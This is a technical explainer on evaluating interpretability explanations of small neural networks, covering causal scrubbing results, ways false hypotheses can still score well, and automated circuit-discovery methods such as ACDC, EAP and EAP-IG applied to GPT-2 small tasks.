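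Each of the three head branches runs from the embedding upwards on its own string, and the remaining terms all come from a fourth string. The model adds these contributions and classifies the result. The experimenters compute the loss using the reference string's label, but the reference string itself is never an input to the model. All four input strings are unbalanced, but the scrubbed model should still output "balanced" because each head receives a string that passes the test whose result that head outputs.

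Over 2,000 such trials, the average loss was 0.52. To put this on a scale, Chan and colleagues also measured what happens when each string receives the model's answer to a different, randomly chosen string. This randomised baseline had a loss of 4.30. The score is then:

loss recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

For experiment 1a it is (4.30 − 0.52) / (4.30 − 0.0003), or 88%.

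The scrubbed model answered "unbalanced" too often. Its average loss was 0.25 when the reference string was unbalanced and 1.31 when it was balanced. One reason is that some strings with equal counts are still unbalanced. For example, `)(()` has equal counts but begins with a closing parenthesis, which heads 1.0 and 2.0 also detect. When the algorithm substitutes such a string for a balanced one, these heads push the output towards "unbalanced".

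Experiment 1b changed the count feature to "the counts are equal and the string starts with an opening parenthesis". The extra condition doesn't change the algorithm's answers, since a string that starts with a closing parenthesis always fails one of the original tests. But it changes which swaps are allowed. The loss on balanced strings halved to 0.65, and the overall score rose to 93%.

The 88% figure did not show that the first feature was wrong. The two versions of the feature agree on most strings, so most swaps were harmless either way. If two features agreed on every string in the dataset, causal scrubbing could not distinguish them, although the model might still behave differently on other strings. Kaufmann (2024), in *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, trained small transformers on a parenthesis task with a deliberately ambiguous rule and found that purely observational tools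 could predict the models' behavior outside their training distribution.

### More detail, lower scores

The later experiments added claims about how the heads get their information. The table gives the results for all of them:

| Experiment | Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0a | Original model | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| 0b | Randomised baseline | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |
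| 1a | Equal count (1.0, 2.0) and nesting depth (2.1) | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| 1b | 1a, with "starts open" added to equal count | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| 2a | 1b, with the sources of 1.0 and 2.0 specified | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
| 2b | 2a, with the formula for head 0.0's output | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| 3a | 1b, with the input to 2.1 split by position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| 3b | 3a, with an adjusted share | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
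| 3c | 3a, with the terms at each position drawn separately | 0.69 | 84% | 87% |
| 3d | 3a, with the layer 1 attention output drawn at random | 0.81 | 81% | 87% |
| 4 | 2b and 3b together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

Experiment 2a tested the hypothesis that heads 1.0 and 2.0 depend only on two inputs from position 1: head 0.0's output, which gives the share of opening parentheses in the whole string, and the embedding, which shows whether the string starts with one. This hypothesis scored 88%. As a control, Chan and colleagues treated head 0.0 as unimportant on these routes and took its output from random strings. This scored 84%, so the evidence that these heads rely on head 0.0 is a difference of four points. Head 1.1 also seems to detect some nesting failures and pass that information on through position 1, so some information may travel by another route.

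Experiment 2b tested the formula for head 0.0. It split the head's output into the value the formula predicts and a remainder, then took the remainder from random strings. The score didn't change, so the single direction seems to carry the information heads 1.0 and 2.0 use. This doesn't confirm that the head computes exactly the share p, because an error in that computation would already have lowered the score in 2a.

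Head 2.1 was harder to explain. In experiment 3a, the head's input at each position came from a different string, which had to agree with the reference only on whether that position passed the nesting-depth test. The score dropped to 77%, and the average loss on balanced strings reached 3.61. Any single position can make the head signal imbalance, so even a small inaccuracy in the feature can cause frequent errors. If 3% of the inputs that pass the test at a given position still carry some signal of imbalance, the chance of drawing at least one such input in 40 independent draws is 1 − 0.97⁴⁰, or about 70%.

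Part of the inaccuracy was in the description of head 0.0, which also pays some attention to earlier positions. Experiment 3b replaced the share pᵢ with a weighted average:

adjusted share = b × (share before position i) + (1 − b) × (share from position i onwards)

The weight b is the estimated fraction of the head's attention that goes to earlier positions, and it depends on the position and the length of the string. The adjusted test still classifies every string correctly when combined with the equal-count test. If half the parentheses are opening ones, a share above half from position i onwards means a share below half before it. Because the later part has more weight in the adjusted share than its length alone would give it, the adjusted share exceeds half exactly when the original share does. The original and adjusted tests can disagree on strings with unequal counts, but those strings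 fail the equal-count test anyway. The change excluded many of the inputs that had passed the original test but still triggered head 2.1, and the score rose to 84%.

More detailed hypotheses usually score lower because they allow more swaps. The scrubbed model in experiment 1a ran on four strings at a time, while the one in experiment 4 combined up to 51: four for each of heads 1.0 and 2.0, 42 for head 2.1 and one for everything else. Many of these swaps feed into one another over several layers. Each slightly wrong feature increases the loss, and here the effects were roughly additive, since the losses in experiments 2b and 3b sum to 1.21 and the combined hypothesis had a loss of 1.22.

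A high score means little if the hypothesis is vague. A hypothesis that treats the whole model as one node, with the feature "the string is balanced", recovers 100% of the loss because it only allows swaps between strings with the same label, but it doesn't explain how the model works. Chan and colleagues' score fell from 93% to 72% because they tried to explain more of the model, and they take the drop as a sign that their detailed account is missing something.

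Extra detail can also raise the score for a bad reason. Experiment 3c divided head 2.1's input at each position into several terms and drew each from a different string, which raised the score from 77% to 84%. Chan and colleagues don't count this as progress, because a stray signal of imbalance within one string is spread over several terms, and mixing terms from different strings can dilute it. The hypothesis also allows all the terms at a position to come from the same string, and drawing them that way gives 77% again, as in experiment 3a. They suggest letting an adversary choose among the swaps that a hypothesis allows, so that a lucky combination can't raise the score.

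### Worse than a constant guess

A comment from the team under the published results pointed out an embarrassing comparison. About 26% of the strings are balanced. A model that ignored its input and always gave "balanced" a probability of 0.26 would have this loss:

−(0.26 × ln 0.26 + 0.74 × ln 0.74) ≈ 0.57 nats

The most detailed hypothesis has a loss of 1.22, so by this measure the scrubbed model does worse than a constant guess based only on how common balanced strings are. The constant guess scores 87% on the loss-recovered scale, which is also higher than experiments 3a to 3d and just below the 88% of 1a, 2a and 2b. Only experiment 1b scores clearly higher.

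The percentages are high because the zero point of the scale, the randomised baseline, is far worse than a constant guess. The baseline keeps the model's extreme confidence but attaches its answers to the wrong strings. It is wrong 39% of the time, and each mistake adds a loss of about 11 nats, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 1 in 60,000. Chan and colleagues knew that this baseline is worse than a calibrated guess, but chose it because they wanted to explain why the model gives the answers it does. They describe the percentage as an aid for comparing losses, not as a meaningful fraction. If the constant guess were the zero point instead, experiment 1b would score about 48%, 1a about 9% and experiment 4 about −113%. The hypotheses would stay in the same order, but one that scores 88% on the current scale would no longer look like a nearly complete explanation.

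The same commenter also defended the result. Causal scrubbing leaves the model very confident, so wrong answers produced by swaps are penalised heavily even if most of the answers are right. The commenter proposed fitting a simple linear correction to the scrubbed model's log probabilities, which could reduce its confidence, and then comparing its loss with that of the constant guess. The commenter predicted that the corrected model would do much better, but gave no measurement. The accuracy figures support the defence to some extent. The scrubbed model in experiment 4 classifies 82% of the strings correctly, while always answering "unbalanced" would get 74%, so some of the information needed for the task remains after all the swaps. Tao Lin, who wrote the software for the experiments, had no objection in principle to scores worse than a constant guess, but replied that the team shouldn't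 expect anyone else to care about them without very extensive justification.

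## Causal scrubbing on induction heads, and false hypotheses that pass

For its second test case of causal scrubbing, Redwood Research studied induction heads in a small language model. Researchers thought they already understood this mechanism.

### The standard account

An induction head continues repeated text by raising the logit of B after "A B ... A". Suppose a text mentions "Mr. Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs. Durs". The name consists of the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", so the model has just read the second "urs" and should predict "ley". On the account that goes back to Elhage and colleagues, this takes two layers:

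1. At the first "ley", a previous token head in layer 0 attends one position back and adds to the residual stream the information that the preceding token was "urs".
2. At the second "urs", the induction head in layer 1 forms its query from the embedding of "urs". Its key at "ley" comes from what the previous token head wrote there. The two match, so the head attends to "ley".
3. The head's value at "ley" comes from the embedding of that token, and its output raises the logit of "ley".

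Under this account, therefore, queries and values depend only on the token embedding, and keys depend only on the previous-token head.

The model had two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLP layers. The team used attention patterns to identify heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads and head 0.0 as the previous token head. They measured the loss on web text, but only after tokens for which induction tends to predict the next token better than word-pair frequencies do. They did not check that induction gives the right answer at each position, because they also wanted to explain what determines when the model uses induction.

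When the induction heads ran on a different text from the rest of the model, the loss rose from 0.160 to 0.213. The score for a hypothesis is the share of this 0.053 that it restores:

loss recovered = (0.213 − L_scrubbed) / 0.053

Here, 0% means a model whose induction heads carry no useful information. On the parenthesis task it meant a model with shuffled answers, so percentages from the two experiments aren't comparable. The swaps were also simpler, because the hypotheses specify only which routes matter. The team paired each text with one other text chosen at random, and fed the random text into every route a hypothesis leaves out.

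### From 35% to 86%

Tested separately, the part about values restored 90% of the loss, the part about keys 79% and the part about queries 51%. Tested together, the three parts restored 35%, leaving the loss at about 0.194. The separate shortfalls add up to 80 percentage points, but the combined shortfall is 65, so the errors overlap somewhat. That is unsurprising, since a faulty key can do little further harm if a faulty query has already directed the head's attention to the wrong token.

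The low score was not a shock to specialists. When the team described the experiment to some of the researchers who had studied induction heads in larger models, their guesses were roughly in the right range. The team then refined the hypothesis step by step, using the score as a guide:

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
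| 1. All layer 0 heads contribute, with attention patterns from the other text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Four layer 0 heads run normally for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. As 2, but for queries three heads act as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| 5. As 4, with exceptions for the previous token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

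Layer 0 heads often attend to the current token, which changes its representation in a predictable way, and an induction head would learn to read the changed version. Refinement 1 therefore lets all the layer 0 heads contribute, but takes their attention patterns from the other text, so the induction heads can't rely on how those patterns vary with context.

Refinement 2 allows for longer matches. In the Dursley example, "D" and "urs" both match, and two matching tokens are better evidence of a repeat than one. Three was the smallest number of positions that captured nearly all of the effect.

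The remaining problems came mostly from heads 0.2 and 0.5, and to some extent from 0.1. These heads often attend to every earlier copy of the current token. Those copies are at different positions in different texts, so an attention pattern taken from another text misses them. Refinement 3 avoided the problem by letting these three heads and the previous token head run normally. It scored 91%, but the team disliked it because it explains almost nothing about what the four heads do.

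Refinement 4 specifies what had been left blank. This model adds position information only to queries and keys, so every copy of a token gives a layer 0 head the same value. Attending to other copies of the current token therefore has the same result as attending to the current token itself. The team split the output of each of the three heads into what it would be if the head attended only to the current token, plus a remainder, and took the remainder from the other text. The previous token head again used its borrowed pattern. The score fell to 86%, but the hypothesis became much more specific.

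The last refinement accounted for the previous token head's irregular attention. For instance, the head tends to skip back over an apostrophe, and on a full stop it attends more than usual to the current token. The team wrote a crude rule to sort positions into typical and atypical, and took replacement attention patterns only from positions of the same type, which brought the total to 89%.

These heads perform induction, but they match on several tokens and draw on most of layer 0. The simple two-head explanation accounts for about a third of their effect on this text. Even the better hypotheses mainly specify which positions and heads matter, and don't fully explain, in terms a person could follow, what information passes along each route.

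### Scrubbing the name-completion circuit

Alexandre Variengien, who helped discover the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small, later tested it with causal scrubbing. He kept the circuit's heads, with separate routes for queries, keys and values at each position, and left the MLP layers on those routes unchanged. He ran everything else on a sentence from the same template with random names. The logit difference was 1.85, or 50% of the original, compared with a published faithfulness score of 87%. A stricter version kept only the direct connections between the circuit's heads and limited the name movers' keys and values to what the first MLP layer computes at the two names. Its logit difference was 0.83, or 22% of the original.

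The results varied widely between sentences, with standard deviations of 57 and 64 percentage points. Because he used 100 sentences, the averages are uncertain by only about 6 points, so the drop from 87% is real. He suspected that different names trigger different structures inside the model.

Variengien gave two reasons for the gap. Resampling does more damage here than the mean ablation used to get the 87%. Causal scrubbing also selects routes, while the faithfulness test selects whole nodes. In the faithfulness test, a name mover could therefore receive the correct output of an induction head directly, through a connection that isn't part of the explanation. He concluded that the explanation was worse than he had thought, but not bad enough to seriously doubt its main findings. Many more routes contribute, and he saw no concise way to describe them.

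### How a false hypothesis can pass

In these experiments, causal scrubbing gave low scores to explanations that were partly right, but it can also give a perfect score to a wrong explanation. In 2023, outside researchers ran Redwood Research's code on small computational graphs they had built themselves, so they knew the right explanation in advance.

The method did well on their opening test. The graph added four digits in a fixed order, ((x₀ + x₁) + x₂) + x₃, and they tried all 24 orderings as hypotheses. The correct ordering had a loss of 0, and so did the one that swaps x₀ and x₁, because the swap doesn't change any intermediate sum. The other orderings had higher losses the more intermediate sums they got wrong. Shuffled answers gave a loss of 68.2.

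They then looked for failures. In one example the input is two bits, with 00, 01, 10 and 11 equally common, and the right answer is their XOR, which is 1 when the bits differ. The model is bad at this and always outputs the first bit. The false hypothesis is that it outputs the second bit. Causal scrubbing may then replace any input with another that has the same second bit:

| Reference input | Right answer | Model's output | Model's error | Possible replacements | Outputs after scrubbing | Average error after scrubbing |
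|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 00, 10 | 0, 1 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 01, 11 | 0, 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 00, 10 | 0, 1 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 01, 11 | 0, 1 | 0.5 |

The average error is 0.5 both before and after scrubbing, so the hypothesis passes even though it gets the model's output wrong on two of the four inputs. The swaps raise the error on some inputs and lower it on others, and these changes cancel out in the average.

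The XOR model is no better than chance. Shuffling its answers also gives an error of 0.5, so strictly the loss-recovered formula divides zero by zero. The next example doesn't have this defect. The input is a list such as [4, 9, 6, 1], whose last entry is 1 or −1 with equal probability and whose other entries are digits from 0 to 9. The right answer is the sum, here 20, but the model always adds 2 too many and outputs 22. Its average absolute error is 2. The false hypothesis is that the last entry is irrelevant, so scrubbing draws it afresh each time:

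- In a quarter of cases −1 replaces 1. The sum falls by 2, which happens to correct the model's mistake, and the error is 0.
- In another quarter 1 replaces −1. The sum rises by 2 on top of the existing mistake, and the error is 4.
- In the remaining half the new entry equals the old one, and the error stays at 2.

The average is ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 4 + ½ × 2 = 2, the same as before. Shuffled answers have an error of 6, so the loss recovered is (6 − 2) / (6 − 2), or 100%. The hypothesis gets this score even though it ignores an input the model uses every time.

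This kind of cancellation can happen only if the model makes mistakes. If the loss is zero on every input, no swap can lower it, so nothing can offset the harm from other swaps. The parenthesis checker had a loss of 0.0003, so almost no cancellation was possible. The name-completion circuit is more exposed because it is measured by logit difference, which has no upper limit. Redwood Research gives the example of that circuit's negative name movers. An explanation that omits them can also omit something helpful without visibly worsening the score.

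Scrubbing can even give a model correct answers that it can't compute. In an example from Redwood Research, the model sees a number and must guess the last bit of its hash, a scrambled code. On easy inputs a right guess scores 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. On hard inputs a right guess scores 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Passing, by answering "I don't know", always scores 0. The best policy is to guess on easy inputs, for an average of 0.5, and pass on hard ones, for an overall average of 0.25. Suppose the hypothesis is that the model's output represents its guess on easy inputs and the correct answer on hard ones. For a hard input whose correct answer is 1, half of the permitted replacements are hard inputs with the same answer, on which the model passes. The other half are easy inputs on which it happens to guess 1, and that guess now scores 10 points. The average on hard inputs therefore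 rises from 0 to 5. The average on easy inputs falls to 0.25, because half the guesses are replaced by passes, but the overall score is still about ten times the original.

### Hypotheses with the same input-output behaviour

Causal scrubbing has another limit, unrelated to averages. It can't distinguish between procedures within a single node of a hypothesis if they are extensionally equivalent, meaning that they give the same output for every input in the dataset. Suppose a graph takes two digits from 1 to 9, computes 1/x₀ and 1/x₁, and checks whether the first result is smaller. A researcher proposes that it checks whether x₀ > x₁. For positive numbers these are the same test, and when the outside group scrubbed this hypothesis the loss was 0. The hypothesis has a single node for the whole comparison, so it constrains the input and output but not the steps between. Similarly, causal scrubbing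 can't show whether a node that sorts a list uses quicksort or mergesort.

A researcher can narrow this down by giving the intermediate steps their own nodes. If the hypothesis specifies the stages of quicksort and the model runs mergesort, the swaps at those stages will hurt the model's performance. But every node covers some computation that the hypothesis doesn't specify, so an explanation always fits a class of mechanisms. Statisticians would call this a problem of identifiability.

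The two checks can give different results on inputs other than the digits 1 to 9, so a perfect score on those digits doesn't reveal the difference. For example, given 2 and −1, x₀ > x₁ is true, but 1/x₀ < 1/x₁ is false because ½ is not less than −1.

### Proposed remedies

The simplest fix for cancellation is to average the absolute change in loss on each example, |loss − scrubbed loss|, instead of subtracting one average loss from the other. This gives 0.5 in the XOR case and 1 in the sum case, instead of 0 in both, so neither hypothesis passes. Opposite errors could still cancel within a single example, but that should happen less often. Some Redwood researchers told the outside group that they had also started looking at individual losses.

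Another proposal, from Redwood Research, is to let an adversary refine the hypothesis. The adversary adds details that each rule out some swaps, looking for one that changes the score. If one exists, the original hypothesis left out something that matters. In the XOR example, the adversary could add that the first bit also matters whenever the second bit is 0. The model would then keep its own correct outputs on 00 and 10, and the average error would drop from 0.5 to 0.25.

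This version doesn't catch the sum example. The error in that example equals 2 plus the new last entry minus the old one. The algorithm preserves the distribution of inputs however the adversary restricts the swaps, so the new and old entries have the same average and the average error stays at 2. A more aggressive adversary that picks the worst permitted replacement every time catches the example. Always inserting 1 gives an error of 2 when the old entry was 1 and 4 when it was −1, for an average of 3. But a worst case gives less information about how wrong a hypothesis is.

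The scheme also has a central unsolved problem. The adversary may want to redraw the model's computational graph in a shape that doesn't fit the original hypothesis, and there is then no obvious way to combine the two. The Alignment Research Center, a group that works on the theory of such explanations, had spent considerable time on essentially this problem by late 2022 without solving it. Redwood Research also suspects that it is computationally infeasible, in general, to check explanations strictly enough to reject every false one.

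A third idea is to drop the loss and compare the scrubbed model's outputs directly with the original model's, for example by KL divergence. This would expose the false hypotheses in both examples above. Redwood Research objects that this test is too strict, because a hypothesis would have to reproduce any noise in the model's behaviour to score well. Even a network with random, untrained weights would need a detailed explanation, although it does nothing interesting. Average loss is the right measure for someone who wants to know why a model does well on average.

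Matching outputs also don't guarantee a complete explanation. A member of the team replied to one advocate of comparing outputs with the example of a model that computes sin x + sin x − sin x. An explanation with a single sin x term reproduces the output exactly but misses the other two terms. This resembles the name-completion circuit, where some heads raise the answer's logit and others lower it. Comparing outputs would still reduce the number of false hypotheses that pass. The objection about noise is also weaker for a model with a narrow task and little noise.

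### Comparison with causal abstraction

The causal abstraction of Geiger and colleagues also uses swaps that should change the answer. In the earlier toy model, node A checks whether the first number is above 3, node B checks whether the second is, and the answer is yes if either check passes. On the input (5, 2, 7), A passes and B fails, so the answer is yes. The experimenter replaces A's activation with the one from the input (1, 9, 4), where A fails, and makes the same replacement in the explanation. The explanation then predicts that the answer changes to no, and the experimenter checks whether the network's answer changes too. Causal scrubbing would never make this swap, because A passes on one input and fails on the other.

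*Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (2023), an earlier version of the Geiger paper, turns this into a graded score called interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of such swaps after which the network and the explanation give the same output. The score compares outputs separately for each swap, so errors on different inputs can't cancel. The XOR hypothesis fails even without a swap, since the first and second bits agree only on 00 and 11.

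Causal scrubbing uses separate copies for each route, so it can mix more inputs in one run and catch errors that swaps in the ordinary graph would miss, though it takes more computation. But a hypothesis in which every node passes on the entire input always gets a perfect score from causal scrubbing, because no two different inputs agree and so no swap is possible. Causal abstraction still makes swaps in that case, and they can reveal that the hypothesis is wrong.

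In practice both methods check only the final output, so an explanation can contain invented steps as long as they never affect the answer. Both also depend on someone proposing the right hypothesis first. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls this a clear limitation of causal abstraction analysis, because a researcher who tests the wrong alignments may miss structure that exists.

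### What the scores mean

A few months after publication, the team wrote in a comment that it had been a substantial mistake to think they knew how to interpret these percentages. It would have been reasonable to call an explanation basically correct if it scored 95%. The actual scores were too low for that, and nobody could tell whether the explanations were "mostly right, with some minor factors missing" or "so wrong as to be basically useless".

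Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's inventors, was blunter in a later review under Redwood Research's post. He still thought causal scrubbing was the most reasonable available measure of how much an explanation covers. But he thought its main contribution was the negative results, which helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research within months. He doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model. He advised researchers who use model internals to judge their techniques by performance on practical tasks, and wished the team had never tried to produce faithful explanations.

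Shlegeris also noted that the method had seen little follow-up. Researchers have little reason to use it, because it is moderately annoying to implement and makes explanations look bad. A colleague pointed to some successes on small models, including an explanation of how a network does modular arithmetic, which held up well under his own version of the test. Most of the known applications date from 2022 and 2023. More recently, the method has appeared mainly in theoretical work. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues listed it among the techniques that causal abstraction unifies.

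With any measure of this kind, researchers must decide how high a score an explanation needs. Neel Nanda debated this with Shlegeris, Ryan Greenblatt and others in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written dialogue from 2023. One participant argued for a bar of about 99%. GPT-2 small already gets most of the way from a crude baseline to GPT-4's loss, so an explanation that recovers 90% of GPT-4's performance might cover only what much weaker models can also do. The participant's rough estimate, which they wanted to double-check, was that losing 2% of the performance would reduce GPT-4 to the level of GPT-3.5.

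Nanda found that point compelling but thought the 99% bar was too high. He thought the important differences between two such models lie in a few crucial places rather than evenly across all text, so an explanation could capture them without reaching 99% overall. He also expected models to be large stacks of boring heuristics that interfere with one another, which would make 99% unattainable. His best example of a component explained on ordinary text was head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the negative name movers. Explaining the head as a copy suppressor recovered 77% of its effect, and a more specific version of that explanation recovered 30–40%.

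They also disagreed about what causes the missing performance. Nanda attributed some of it to clumsy ablations, which push a model outside its normal range, for example by bringing in odd information from another text or by removing one of two heads that normally cancel. The participant who disagreed with him replied that the explanation might be wrong in an important way. Nanda accepted that a different algorithm hidden in an unexplained 50% would be very bad. The other participant was open, in theory, to retraining the rest of the model around the explanation or fitting a linear function on top of it, which might avoid damage caused only by the ablation.

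## Automated circuit search on a year-comparison task

Researchers found the name-completion circuit by hand, choosing each patching experiment after seeing the results of the last. In 2023 they began to automate this search. They often test the automated methods on a year-comparison task called greater-than, because they can check the results against a circuit already found by hand.

### The task and its manual circuit

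Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 small sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Any two-digit number above 32 is a sensible continuation. Because there are many right answers, they didn't compare the logits of two tokens. They added up the probabilities of all the right endings and subtracted those of all the wrong ones:

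probability difference = Σ p(y) over y > 32 − Σ p(y) over y ≤ 32

The score runs from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 small averaged 0.817 over 10,000 sentences with different nouns and years. In the corrupted prompts, the last two digits of the start year are changed to 01. A component that normally makes years after the start year more likely will then do so for nearly all years, including ones such as 15 that are wrong for the original sentence.

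Hanna and colleagues worked backwards from the output with path patching. The strongest direct effects came from MLP layers 8 to 11 and head 9.1, all acting at the final token. The MLP layers receive the start year through attention heads. Path patching into these layers identified head 9.1 again and six others (5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11). These heads attend from the final token's position to "32" and copy it to that position.

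Multiplying each component's output by the matrix that produces the logits shows what it contributes. The heads mostly raise the logit of "32". MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of years above 32, while MLP 11 raises those of roughly the first 50 years after it. MLP 8 acts mainly through the later layers. Patching its direct route to the output lowered the score by 14%, while patching its routes through other MLPs lowered it by 39%.

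No single neuron can make the comparison, because a neuron can only add a scaled copy of one fixed pattern to the logits, and the right pattern changes with the start year. Together, the ten most important of MLP 10's 3,072 neurons produce a rough version of the comparison. Researchers have since studied this task with transcoders, sparse networks that stand in for an MLP layer.

The score was 0.727, or 89% of the original, with corrupted input everywhere except along the circuit's paths. It fell to −0.366 when only those paths received corrupted input. The circuit also activates when it shouldn't, for example on sentences that give the end year first and ask for the start year.

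### ACDC

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned the backwards search into an algorithm called ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit DisCovery. The user supplies clean and corrupted prompts and a threshold τ. Let H be the part of the graph that remains, and let D(H) be the average KL divergence between the full model's output and the output of H. Any edge missing from H carries its activation from the corrupted prompt. The algorithm is:

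1. Start with H as the whole graph, and sort the nodes from output to input.
2. At the current node, patch one incoming edge with its corrupted activation and run the model.
3. If D rises by less than τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Repeat for the node's other incoming edges, then move to the next node.

Suppose τ is 0.01 and D is currently 0.020. Patching the first edge raises D to 0.023, so ACDC removes it. Patching the second raises D from 0.023 to 0.051, so ACDC keeps it. The threshold limits how much each removal can raise D, but many small increases can still add up.

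Each step of ACDC is a very simple causal scrubbing test of whether an edge matters. ACDC doesn't determine what information the edge carries, so a researcher still has to interpret the circuit afterwards.

On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the manual circuit, and they covered all five of its component types. The manual circuit has 262 edges in the version that Conmy and colleagues coded, so ACDC recovered about a quarter of them. The total of 262 depends partly on a judgement call. Conmy and colleagues included early connections to the heads' queries only from the early MLP layers, because including all of them would have more than doubled the circuit.

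The well-known 68-edge circuit came from a single run, which used the probability difference instead of KL divergence and a threshold of 0.01585. Conmy and colleagues also varied the threshold and plotted the share of edges in the manually found circuit that ACDC recovered against the share of other edges it wrongly kept. The area under this curve is 1 for a perfect method and 0.5 for random selection. ACDC scored 0.853 with KL divergence and 0.461 with the probability difference. The second score was low partly because Conmy and colleagues filled the gaps between measured points pessimistically.

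ACDC has trouble with redundancy. It permanently removes whichever of an OR gate's two inputs it tests first and then has to keep the other, so the result depends on the search order.

ACDC also tends to miss components that work against the right answer. When the goal is to keep the logit difference high, removing a negative name mover counts as an improvement. With KL divergence, ACDC found the negative heads in the name-completion circuit, but only at a very low threshold that also included heads outside the published circuit.

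### Estimating every patch at once

ACDC runs the model once for every edge it considers. In a larger model each run takes longer and there are more edges to test. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, replaces these runs with an estimate based on gradients. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applies this estimate to edges, and the resulting method is called edge attribution patching (EAP).

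Let L be the measure of the output, a an edge's clean activation and a′ its corrupted one. Patching the edge changes L by L(a′) − L(a). For a small change in the activation, L is close to a straight line, so a first-order Taylor expansion gives:

L(a′) ≈ L(a) + (a′ − a) · ∇L(a)

The estimated effect of the patch is therefore:

L(a′) − L(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∇L(a)

Activations are vectors, so the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For example, if the activation has only one entry, which would fall from 3 to 1, and the gradient is 0.5, the estimated change in L is (1 − 3) × 0.5 = −1.

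Edge attribution patching (EAP) takes two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair. The forward passes, one on the clean prompt and one on the corrupted prompt, give every component's activations. The backward pass, through the clean run, gives the gradient at every component's input. EAP then estimates the effect of patching each edge as the dot product of the change in its sender's output and the gradient at its receiver's input. Patching every edge of GPT-2 small separately would take about 32,000 forward passes per prompt pair.

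EAP then ranks the edges by the absolute value of their scores, so edges with a strong negative effect can also enter the circuit. The researcher chooses how many of the top-ranked edges to keep.

Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on three tasks whose circuits had already been found by hand. EAP had the largest area under the curve on two of them, and ACDC with KL divergence had the largest on the third. But EAP's estimates of patching effects were not very accurate. On the third task, in which a four-layer model completes the documentation of a Python function, they explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects and were about twice as large as those effects. Running ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept gave better results than EAP alone, so they recommend running EAP first and then ACDC.

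### When the gradient is flat

A gradient describes L only near the clean activation, and patching can move the activation a long way. Take L(a) = min(a, 1), which rises with a until it reaches 1 and then stays flat. If the clean activation is 2 and the corrupted one is 0, the true effect is:

L(0) − L(2) = 0 − 1 = −1

At a = 2 the gradient is 0, so attribution patching gives (0 − 2) × 0 = 0. The edge looks irrelevant even though patching it removes the whole effect.

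Averaging the gradient along the path between the two activations fixes this. The gradient is 0 as the activation falls from 2 to 1, and 1 as it falls from 1 to 0, so the average is ½. The estimate becomes (0 − 2) × ½ = −1, which is correct. This always works for a single activation, because adding up a function's slope along a path gives its total change.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, used this idea, known as integrated gradients, in a method called EAP-IG. They blend the clean and corrupted input embeddings in m steps, compute the gradients at each step and average them:

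score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the sender's clean and corrupted outputs, x and x′ are the clean and corrupted embeddings, and ∇ᵥ is the gradient at the receiver's input. With m = 1, the formula takes the gradient only on the clean prompt and reduces to EAP. They chose m = 5, which is about five times slower than EAP but still much faster than patching each edge. In the example above, five steps would sample the gradient at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The average gradient is 0.4, so the estimate is −0.8.

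EAP-IG also makes KL divergence usable. The divergence between the clean run and itself is 0, its minimum, so its gradient there is 0 and EAP would score every edge 0. EAP-IG uses gradients at blended inputs, where they are usually not 0.

The method is no longer exact in a deep network, because blending the embeddings changes all the activations together, whereas patching one edge changes only what passes along it. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's errors were not consistently smaller than EAP's, but its scores correlated better with the true patching effects, and its top few dozen edges more often matched those from true patching.

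### How the circuits performed

Hanna and colleagues tested both methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They built each circuit outwards from the output, repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edge that led into the circuit so far. They measured faithfulness on the scale where 0 is the corrupted result and 1 is the full model's. They also built circuits from the true effect of patching each edge on its own:

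| Task and example | Faithfulness of the circuits |
|---|---|
| Greater-than | EAP-IG about 0.1 above EAP for small circuits |
| Country of a capital ("Tirana, the capital of") | EAP-IG at least 0.2 above EAP at every size |
| Verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet") | EAP fails completely below 1,000 edges; EAP-IG does far better |
| Category of an object ("diamonds, and other") | EAP reaches about half of full faithfulness at 2,000 edges; EAP-IG with KL divergence reaches all of it |
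| Name completion | Both level off near 0.6 with logit difference; true patching soon passes 0.8 |
| Gender bias ("The nurse said that") | Both exceed 0.8, but true patching does better up to 500 edges |

EAP failed on verb agreement partly because it gave a low score to the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP layer. Without that edge, many heads in its circuit had no clean input. In the larger models GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, EAP-IG again did better wherever the two methods differed.

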